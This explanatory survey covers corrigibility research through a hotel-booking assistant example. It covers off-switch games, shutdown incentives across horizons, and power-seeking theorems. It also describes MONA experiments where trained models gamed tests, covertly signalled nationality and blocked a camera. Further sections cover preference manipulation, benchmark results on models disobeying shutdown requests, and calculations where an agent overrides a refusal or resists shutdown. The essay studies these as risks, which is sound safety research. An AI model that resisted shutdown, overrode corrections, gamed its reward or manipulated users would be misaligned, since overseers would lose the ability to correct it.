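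If each question carries a penalty, the penalties for asking before every action soon outweigh the benefits. A household robot that asked whether to shut off before it picked up a mug, rinsed a plate or touched a cushion would be almost useless. The best robot will therefore sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking. This is incorrigible by the standard of the original game, because the human gets no chance to press the switch first. Yet the robot may still stop whenever someone tells it to. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. When their robots disobeyed a shutdown order, they mostly paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan that had prompted the order.

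### The objection about wrong models

A reader of the post objected that the danger lies in a wrong model of how Alice's behaviour relates to her values, or a prior that excludes her real values, more than in human irrationality. If the robot knows exactly how Alice errs, it can correct for her errors and still learn what she wants. The reader also doubted that people can safely judge small steps, since someone who approves individual bits sent over an internet connection has no idea what the whole message will do.

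Freedman and Gleave accepted that wrong models are a severe problem. Gleave gave the example of a robot convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, the robot concludes that you are too embarrassed to admit to such plain tastes. More requests for chocolate won't change its mind, because it explains them the same way. A separate reply to the reader favoured systems that can cope with a wrong model of the human, perhaps by staying uncertain about which model is right, since no one can eliminate every error.

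In the off-switch game, the robot's reason to accept redirection comes from its beliefs about the human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had already raised the general problem that a mistake in those beliefs can remove this reason. The first version of an advanced system will probably contain mistakes, so it should have a reason to accept redirection even if its own code is wrong.

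There is still little work on the repeated game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) has many states, and in each one the AI chooses between acting and asking for oversight. The AI asks because of rewards it has learned, rather than because it is uncertain about what people want. It learns to defer where the risk is high and to act alone where it is safe. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if the robot is uncertain, but leaves repeated signalling to later work.

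### How much error an agent will tolerate

The theorem that waiting is never worse assumes that the human doesn't err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who sometimes does, allowing an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). This human errs more often when β is larger and when less is at stake. With β = 10, Alice would wrongly refuse a hotel worth 10 to her 27 per cent of the time, but one worth 40 only 2 per cent.

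Whether the robot should defer depends on how its uncertainty compares with the human's error rate. A robot that is certain what an action is worth should defer only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it is certain of its task and the toddler can't judge its driving.

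Wängberg and colleagues extended the calculation to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. Waiting lets Alice stop a bad booking, but she may also refuse a good one. Rob should book without waiting if the expected value of the good bookings she would refuse exceeds the expected harm from the bad ones she would stop.

If the agent's belief about the hotel's value is uniform from −L to M, and the human's answer is equally likely to be wrong whatever the hotel is worth, then asking and acting without asking have the same expected value when the probability of a wrong answer is L²/(L² + M²).

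| Rob's belief about the hotel's worth | Chance that Alice dislikes it | Highest error rate at which Rob should defer |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 31% |
| −25 to 75 | 25% | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 1.2% |
| −5 to 95 | 5% | 0.3% |

The 1.2 per cent figure comes from Neth. The table shows a second way learning reduces deference. If Alice gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, Rob should defer to her at first and stop once he becomes confident, even though her answers are still just as reliable. Asking carries no penalty here, and the formula doesn't include the number of bookings left.

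### Hearing "no" and booking anyway

With an error rate of 2 per cent, the confident assistant in the third row of the table should no longer defer. Neth shows that it still loses nothing by listening to Alice. If she says no, the chance that she wants the hotel falls from 90 to about 16 per cent. But she would gain 45 on average if she does want it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8, and the assistant books despite her refusal.

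Asking again could change this. If Alice's errors are independent, two refusals lower the chance that she wants the hotel to 0.4 per cent, and booking would then lose about 4.8. An assistant that can ask again should defer to a repeated "no" even if it is right to discount a single one. Asking again doesn't help if both answers have the same cause, such as Alice deceiving herself or having a strategic reason to mislead.

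Neth's main worry is that a good prior may be as hard to write down as a good utility function. Once answers can mislead the agent, whether it defers depends on its prior. A hard-to-specify prior would therefore weaken the appeal of the off-switch game, which was that designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly because an uncertain agent would defer anyway.

Some agents might decline a reliable answer even if getting it took no time or effort. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down evidence because evidence is occasionally misleading. An agent that uses a range of probabilities instead of a single figure can do the same. Designers might have good reasons to build either kind, since many people are cautious in these ways.

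An agent may also doubt that it will respond to evidence correctly. Exact updating by the rules of probability is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can only approximate it. Neth argues that for any chance of updating wrongly, however small, there is some situation in which an agent that maximizes expected utility should refuse free information. Extra rounds don't solve this problem, because a mishandled answer would also affect every later booking.

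### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far, we have assumed that the human knows everything relevant about the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the human is rational, feedback is free, and both sides want the same thing.

In their first example, an assistant has some code that would delete files on a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

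| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell whether its code is legacy or modern. Her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. Suppose the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then tell the type of code from whether the assistant asks, and the average payoff rises to 7/4.

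Giving the person more information can reduce deference further. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always ask before running code if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it should ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The average payoff then rises from 1 to 4/3, and the assistant asks half as often. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which an assistant that knows less defers less.

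Complete communication solves this problem. If the assistant in the first example can tell the person which type of code it has, she can make every decision herself, and the average payoff rises to 2. Limited communication, however, can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which the assistant always waits, but almost never does once it can send one additional message. The extra message never lowers the best achievable payoff, but reaching the better outcomes it makes possible may require the assistant to act alone in most cases.

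The game has one round, but one of its general results is relevant to repeated rounds. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is always an optimal arrangement in which it never waits. Alice's advantage over Rob is that she knows her own taste. If he learns her taste fully and also knows more about hotels, he meets this condition, and waiting for her cannot increase their shared payoff.

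*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent a small set of separate utility functions for corrigible behaviour. The paper first analyses them for one round, then extends them to several steps. Because this kind of deference doesn't rely on the agent being unsure what people want, it needn't disappear once the agent has learned this.

### Asking by bookings left and strength of belief

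A small version of the hotel problem combines learning, a penalty for asking and a horizon. Suppose the hotel is worth 30 to Alice if she likes it and −20 if she doesn't. These are the averages of the positive and negative parts of the original range of −40 to 60, so if Rob is 60 per cent confident that she likes it, a booking is again worth 10 on average. Rob can ask one question before each booking, with a penalty of 2, and the answer is right four times in five. He learns nothing from the stays.

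Rob can solve the problem by backward induction. For the last booking, he compares asking with not asking at each level of belief. He then does the same for the booking before it, using the values he just calculated, and so on back to the first booking.

| Rob's belief that Alice likes the hotel | 1 left | 3 left | 5 left | 10 left | 20 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Don't ask | Don't ask | Don't ask | Don't ask | Ask |
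| 9% | Don't ask | Don't ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 27% | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 60% | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 86% | Don't ask | Don't ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 96% | Don't ask | Don't ask | Don't ask | Ask | Ask |

Each "yes" moves Rob down one row, and each "no" moves him up one. At 60 per cent, asking is worthwhile even before the last booking, because it cuts his expected loss from 8 to 5.2 and adds only 2 for the asking. At 86 per cent, one answer can't improve that booking, because a "no" would only bring him back to 60 per cent, where he would still book.

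The same question is useful when more bookings remain, because two refusals would lower his confidence to 27 per cent and change his decision. If he starts at 86 per cent, his expected loss over three bookings is 8.6 without asking and 9.3 with asking, including the loss from the questions themselves. Over four bookings, it is 11.4 without asking and 10.9 with asking, so he should ask. If he starts at 96 per cent, asking is worthwhile only when at least ten bookings remain.

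The table also shows that asking is different from deferring. With five bookings left and 86 per cent confidence, Rob should ask Alice, but book the hotel even if she says no. Her answer gives him evidence for later bookings, but one refusal isn't enough to outweigh what he already believes. Alice may see this as disobedience, because he asked her and then did the opposite of what she said.

If a question cost 4 instead of 2, Rob would not ask before the last booking at any belief in the table. The number of bookings left also affects whether he should ask. Suppose the cost stays at 2 and he starts with ten bookings, 60 per cent sure. He asks before each of the first two and hears "yes" both times. He is now 96 per cent sure with eight bookings left, so he stops asking. If he had started with twelve, the same answers would have left him equally sure with ten bookings left, and he should have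 asked a third time.

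## Whether a short horizon makes an agent less correctable or more

Rob stopped asking with eight bookings left, though he would have asked again with ten. This makes him look less correctable as his job runs out. But people mean several things when they call an agent correctable, and the horizon affects each differently:

- **Asking unprompted.** The agent seeks a person's view before anyone offers it.
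- **Heeding a correction already given.** The agent changes its action when a person objects.
- **Not resisting shutdown.** The agent stops when told to, and does nothing beforehand to block the order.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) splits the last of these into complying with shutdown requests and not trying to prevent them. It applies both requirements only in specified circumstances, since people may want different behaviour in different situations. It also allows an agent to encourage its own shutdown, which may be desirable if continuing would lead to catastrophe.

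By Rob's rule, NΔ > c, a short horizon reduces unprompted asking if questions have a cost, but not if they are free.

Once Alice has said no to a hotel, nobody has to go to the trouble of asking her again. Her answer is as useful for the current booking with one booking left as with a hundred. Rob should drop the hotel if its expected value to her, given what she has said, is below zero.

A long horizon can make Rob less willing to heed Alice if he can learn whether she likes a hotel by booking it. In the previous section's last example, the hotel is worth either 30 or −20 to Alice, and one "no" from her lowers Rob's confidence that she likes it from 60 to 27 per cent. If this is the last booking, going ahead would lose 6.4 on average, so he heeds her.

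Now suppose that two bookings remain and one stay would show whether she likes the hotel. Going ahead gains 1.8 on average, because Rob can book the hotel again if she does. He would therefore override her refusal and test the hotel. If her answers were right 99% of the time instead of 80%, he would do this only with more than 44 bookings left. When asking is easy, he can ask her again instead.

### What an agent loses by being switched off

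Shutdown takes away whatever the agent expected to achieve in its remaining decisions, so a shorter horizon usually leaves it less to lose. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a formula for an agent with a fixed goal that places no value on human control. The agent earns r at each step, and people shut it down for good with probability p per step. It can also spend one step removing the threat, at a cost C, and then run undisturbed. Its gain from doing so is

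−C + γr/(1−γ) − r/(1−γ(1−p))

The middle term is what the agent earns after removing the threat, and the last term is what it would have earned by carrying on under it. The table uses p = 1 per cent and C = 0, with all values in multiples of r.

| γ | Effective horizon | Value of carrying on | Value of resisting | Gain from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.00 | −0.98 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 9.00 | −0.17 |
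| 0.95 | 20 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 48.7 |

If C = 0, the gain from resisting shutdown is zero at γ = 1/(1+√p), where p is the chance of shutdown per step. This corresponds to an effective horizon of 1 + 1/√p steps. If p is 1 per cent, resisting benefits the agent only when its horizon is longer than 11 steps. If p is 0.01 per cent, the horizon must be longer than 101 steps. With a shorter horizon, the agent loses more by interrupting its work than it gains in security. A positive C raises the threshold. The model assumes that every attempt to resist succeeds, so it makes resistance look easier than it is.

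An agent that is unsure of its goal may gain from being stopped. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a human veto lowers the expected success of an agent that has a settled goal and sees no corrective value in the veto. Even an agent with the correct goal of promoting human welfare then has an incentive to make people less likely to use their veto, since it could do this without harming them. If the agent is unsure of its goal, its beliefs are well calibrated and the human is rational, the incentive reverses and the agent prefers to defer.

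For Rob, a shutdown order is evidence about how useful he is. If it convinces him that nothing he could book would please Alice, he loses nothing by stopping, whatever the horizon. If he still has doubts, the horizon matters. Suppose the order leaves him 27 per cent sure that she would like the hotel. One more question would settle the matter, and he learns nothing from the stays. His expected gain from staying on is then:

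| Bookings left | If the question is free | If the question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 164 | 144 |

An agent is most willing to ask questions when asking carries no penalty and many decisions remain. It also has the most to lose from shutdown then, because it expects to learn what people want and then serve them well. This is why the robot in the hundred-round off-switch game ignored its shutdown order. Fully updated deference is the extreme case of this problem.

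### When the payoff comes at the end

These calculations assume that the agent receives a reward at every step. Many tasks give a reward only on completion, so an agent with fewer steps left can have more to lose. If finishing is worth 100 and γ is 0.9, carrying on is worth 12 with 20 steps left, 59 with five and 90 with one.

Tests of current models give some evidence of this pattern. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests at ten points in recorded tasks and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from the authorised operator. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the models disobeyed 0.3 per cent of requests in the earliest part of the conversation and 1.2 per cent in the last. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. Claims that the task was nearly finished became more common towards the end, which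 accounts for part of the increase. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but delayed stopping because it had not yet submitted its finished fix.

Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks, gave a different result. Disobedience peaked at 4.5 per cent near the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. The rate for Qwen 3.8 27B fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because it flagged fewer requests as suspicious as the task went on. When Biyani and colleagues left out the signature check, Qwen's overall rate on this benchmark rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent. Whether the model treated the request as genuine seems to have mattered more here than how much work was left. Position in the conversation is only a rough measure of remaining work, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

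### Farsightedness and power

Designers might give an agent the wrong goal, so they need to know how the horizon affects shutdown across many possible goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. They measured an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions.

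A short horizon can make an agent more willing to be shut down. Suppose shutdown leads to one permanent state, while staying on leads through a temporary state to a choice of nine permanent ones. Every state gets a random reward from the same distribution. An agent that cares only about the next state compares the shutdown state with the temporary one and prefers shutdown half the time. An agent that cares only about its long-run average compares all ten permanent states and prefers shutdown one time in ten.

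Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for agents that maximize average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. In many environments, most reward functions lead such agents to avoid shutdown. In a version of Pac-Man without the usual scoring, most reward functions make it best to keep the player alive, since a dead player can reach only the "game over" state.

Training narrows the range of goals an agent might have, but may not remove the problem. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered an agent that has learned a goal consistent with its training and then faces a choice about shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. They counted the states the agent could reach and keep revisiting. Such a state matters if the discounted number of visits is more than one, because its reward can then outweigh an equal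 reward for shutting down. A state the agent reaches at the tenth step and never leaves meets this condition if γ is above about 0.82.

If n states pass, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of the possible goals. That fraction is half for one state and 90 per cent for nine. As γ rises, more states pass. The proof assumes that training picks a goal at random from those that fit the data, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cannot reach anything it saw in training from the new situation.

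A short horizon doesn't entirely remove an agent's incentive to resist correction. The extended version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that a plain reward maximizer declines to shut down whenever continuing is worth strictly more than shutting down, which can happen with only one step left. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that the discount rate affects which actions count as seeking power. A short-sighted agent might gather power it can use immediately, while a farsighted agent might gather power that lasts.

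Avoiding shutdown is also very different from taking control. Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that they give no extended argument for this claim.

### Training on one step at a time

A designer who can't shorten an agent's job can still shorten the horizon over which training rewards it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training the agent to maximize only the reward for its current action. That reward combines the immediate result with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

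MONA is a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a series of actions its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues proved that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has no incentive to control those beyond the current step.

They tested the method in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, more thorough tests.

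In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each application from its summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality covertly through the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA training, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

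The remaining test most closely resembles shutdown. An agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box going in. Agents with longer optimization horizons learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, but an agent trained one step at a time did not. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find a horizon that avoided the cheating.

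Blocking a camera and disabling an off switch both take effort now and benefit the agent later. The theorem therefore suggests that a MONA agent would have no reason to interfere with its off switch unless the overseer's approval rewarded doing so. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test this directly.

MONA doesn't stop an agent from earning an undeserved reward with a single action, such as flattering the user, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. The method also fails if approval depends on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval for the loan summaries on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the agent again learned to pass on nationality. A MONA agent will miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues propose the method for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current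 ones.

### Influence over what people want

An agent can also avoid correction by changing what the person wants. If Alice stops caring where she stays, she will never correct Rob again. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study people whose preferences respond to what an AI does. In their definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would if the AI did nothing. They find that the optimization horizon affects these incentives in three ways, only two of which favour short horizons.

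A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten steps to manipulate someone, an agent that optimizes over five can't learn to do it.

A longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for an agent to change a person's preferences. In one example, a recommender system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but after his conversion he rates each further step of conspiracy content at 100. The total is therefore positive from the third step onwards.

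Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a person who can switch once, irreversibly, between two sets of preferences. If the switch leads to a higher long-run average reward than any policy that avoids it, switching is optimal when the horizon is long enough. The arithmetic resembles Rob's rule for asking. An agent should accept a single loss of K to gain g more reward per step if the horizon is longer than K/g steps.

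But an agent with a short horizon can miss the harm that its influence does. Clickbait raises a user's interest today but erodes their trust in later recommendations. An agent with a horizon of one always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can see that the lost trust outweighs the gain. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Similarly, if Rob's only reward were Alice's reaction to today's booking, he would have reason to oversell a poor hotel. If next month's bookings also counted, he would have reason to be honest, because she might stop trusting him.

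These findings are compatible with the results for MONA, because clickbait earns its reward in a single step and MONA was not designed to stop single-step cheating. The overseer's approval could discourage clickbait, but only if the overseer foresees the loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

### Designs that build deference in

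In the off-switch game, the agent defers because it expects to learn something useful. Three newer designs give it other reasons.

Hudson's corrigibility transformation modifies an existing goal so that the agent accepts correction. The agent is given a way to reject changes to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. For each action, it predicts the total reward it would earn under the original goal if it rejected all changes. Its reward for the action is that prediction, whether or not it rejects changes, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward (its discount factor γ is 0), but the prediction can cover as long a horizon as the original goal did.

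Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch costs 1, and a human is about to tell the agent to stop. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and reject changes | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and accept changes | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch and reject changes | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and accept changes | 9 | 9.1 |

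Transforming the goal changes the agent's best policy from ignoring the human to leaving the switch alone and stopping when told.

Hudson proved that the transformed goal is corrigible and that it leads to the same task performance until a change arrives. The original goal must not reward avoiding changes for its own sake, and the performance result assumes that the world doesn't respond differently depending on the agent's goal. Blocking a correction must also have some downside for the agent, or the agent will be indifferent between blocking it and allowing it. In a small simulated world, the trained agent usually disabled a false shutdown signal and left the genuine one working, while agents trained in other ways almost never did both.

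The transformation makes the agent heed corrections and accept shutdown at any horizon, but doesn't give it any new reason to ask questions. The agent otherwise acts as it would have under the original goal, so if too few decisions remain to justify a question, it still won't ask.

*The Oversight Game* focuses more on asking. In its main version, the AI and the human both maximize the discounted total of a shared reward over an unlimited future. The reward consists of penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. In one test, these penalties were 50, 0.1 and 0.1. If we ignore effects on later steps, asking and overseeing are worthwhile when the proposed action has more than a 0.4 per cent chance of being unsafe. The number of steps left doesn't change this threshold, because asking protects against an unsafe action at the current step.

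If the players have any safe way to play, then one of the safe ways uses the least oversight, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone without giving up safety. By another theorem, which covers players whose rewards differ, if the AI gains by acting instead of asking in some state, the human doesn't lose. This requires that the players' incentives move together in a precise sense and that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

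If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ, the human may lose as much as 4κ/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1, this limit rises from 4 at γ = 0.9 to 40 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee weakens as the horizon grows. The human also can't intervene unless the AI asks. In the test that used penalties, the share of runs with unsafe actions fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and each player intervened about 28 per cent of the time by the end. A second test used language models, including one that played the human.

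*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes rewarding an agent directly for deferring. It ranks five aims: deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful. In each round, the agent earns 1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. The weights on the higher-ranked aims are large enough that usefulness can't outweigh them.

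For a single round, the paper proves that the agent always waits if it can, even when the human makes mistakes. Since the reward for waiting doesn't depend on what the answer is worth, the agent would also seek approval for trivial actions.

The theorem for several rounds covers only extremely short-sighted agents. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Bγ/(1−γ), where B is the sum of the first four weights plus the most that usefulness can contribute. One of these margins is at most w, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. B includes w and three larger weights, so it is more than 4w. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1−γ) is less than 1, which means γ is below 1/9 and the effective horizon is below 1.125 decisions.

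A more farsighted agent of this kind might still be safe, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The bound on the probability of failure is also weak over many rounds. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the bound multiplies the effect of the agent's errors by about a billion.

The paper also gives a reason to keep safety checks short. No program can decide for every possible agent whether that agent will ever violate these rules, but an auditor can feasibly check what an agent will do over a limited number of steps.

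### The three behaviours compared

The table applies to an agent like Rob that has none of these designs. A short horizon means one booking left, and a long one means many. The proved entries hold if Rob maximizes Alice's expected payoff and updates his beliefs correctly. The inferred entries extend the worked examples, and those for shutdown also require steady payoffs and an order that leaves Rob thinking he might still be useful.

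| Behaviour | Short horizon, free questions | Short horizon, costly questions | Long horizon, free questions | Long horizon, costly questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking unprompted | Asks if the answer could change the booking (proved) | Asks only if the gain on one booking exceeds the cost (proved) | Asks if the answer could change any booking (proved) | Asks more than with a short horizon, but eventually stops (proved) |
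| Heeding a correction already given | Heeds it if the booking now looks harmful (proved) | Heeds it if the booking now looks harmful (proved) | Can ask again instead of testing the refusal (inferred) | May book anyway in order to learn (inferred) |
| Not resisting shutdown | Has little to lose by stopping (inferred) | Has least to lose (inferred) | Has most to lose (inferred) | Has much to lose, minus the cost of learning (inferred) |

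## Decisions that cannot be undone

The stopping rules in the earlier sections let an agent accept a small chance of error. If Rob books a bad hotel, Alice has one bad stay, and her later bookings are unaffected. This reasoning fails when a single mistake can ruin everything that follows.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a trap, a state it can't leave, where it earns 0 per step. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap. Whatever it does, its loss in at least one of the two environments grows in proportion to the horizon.

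Most learning algorithms find the best option by trying every one. Kosoy points out that such algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter. To avoid traps, an agent needs information from somewhere other than its own experiments. It can wait for events to supply the information or ask someone.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have studied this problem in decisions about nature. A government that preserves a forest this year can still clear it for farming next year, but it can't bring back a forest it has cleared. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that this asymmetry gives waiting a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Henry's example was a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that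 planners who replace uncertain amounts with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value. It arises when the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible and waiting brings information, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis.

Suppose a hotel offers Alice a contract that commits her to stay there on all her remaining trips. Under Rob's original belief, each booking is worth 10 on average if he makes it without knowing her taste, and 18 if he learns her taste first. He can sign now, or let her skip the hotel on the first trip and decide afterwards. By then she will have seen the hotel at a friend's wedding and will know whether she likes it.

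| Trips after the first | Sign now | Wait, but learn nothing | Quasi-option value | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| 9 | 100 | 90 | 72 | 162 |

Rob should sign if there is one later trip but wait if there are two or more, even though signing has a positive expected value. If Alice could leave the contract after the first trip, he would sign regardless of the number of later trips, because he would gain 10 on the first and still be free to use what she learned.

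Traeger (2013) shows in *What's the Option?* that a decision-maker should commit now only if the expected gain exceeds the value of committing later without learning anything plus the quasi-option value, which is the extra value of learning before deciding. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0 with equal probability. Starting now gains 1 on average. Waiting to learn the payoff gains 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth 1.5β today if β is the discount factor between the two periods. Waiting is better if β is above 2/3, so giving more weight to the future strengthens the case for waiting in this example.

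If Rob can ask Alice before he signs, he doesn't need to wait for the wedding. With two later trips, asking first is worth 3 × 18 = 54, less the cost of the question. Waiting is worth 36, so he should ask if the question costs less than 18. If he couldn't wait, he should ask at any cost up to 24, since signing without asking is worth only 30. The question is worth less when he can wait because he will soon get the answer anyway.

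Waiting can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD's example, delaying climate policy avoids sunk costs but allows irreversible warming. There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than conventional questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

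### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

An AI system that drives a car or assists in surgery often can't wait, but it may have someone to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces T situations in turn. In each, it either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is therefore the product of the payoffs:

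μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. A regret of 0.02 means the agent is 2 percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe.

An ordinary regret bound shows only that the average loss per round goes to zero, which is too weak here. Suppose an agent takes a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in 1,000 of a million rounds. Its average risk per round is only 0.001 per cent, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks must also go to zero.

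The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions, so it needs a way to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numbers, so the distance r between any two situations can be measured. They assume that if the agent copies what the mentor would do in a situation at distance r from its own, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round differs from the mentor's by at most L × r, where L is a constant. They call this local generalization.

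Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, worst-case regret in the general problem goes to 1 if the share of rounds in which the agent asks questions goes to zero. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and learning which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent can't ask about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but after 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is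 about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that isn't too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible assignment of two actions matches some policy in the class. The rules "book if the price is below p" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule books a hotel while rejecting a cheaper one.

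Plaut and colleagues' guarantee holds in either of two cases. In one, the class has a finite VC dimension d and no group of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all situations were equally likely. In the other, an adversary may choose the situations freely, but the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension d, a stricter measure of richness. With two possible actions, the bounds are:

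Expected regret: O((dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T)

Expected number of questions: O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Wⁿ))

Here O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", and W is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. In the adversarial case, the bound does not contain σ. Another theorem covers more than two actions.

Both regret and the rate of asking go to zero, but slowly if n is large. The table shows the powers of T for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and other factors.

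| Numbers needed to describe a situation, n | Share of rounds with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |

### How the agent recognizes an unfamiliar situation

The algorithm combines a standard learning method, Hedge, with a test of familiarity. Hedge keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. In randomly chosen rounds, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and considers the action that policy prescribes.

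Before acting, the agent compares its current situation with the earlier ones that it found unfamiliar and asked about, considering only those in which the mentor chose the action it now proposes. If the nearest of these is more than T^(−2/(2n+1)) away, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

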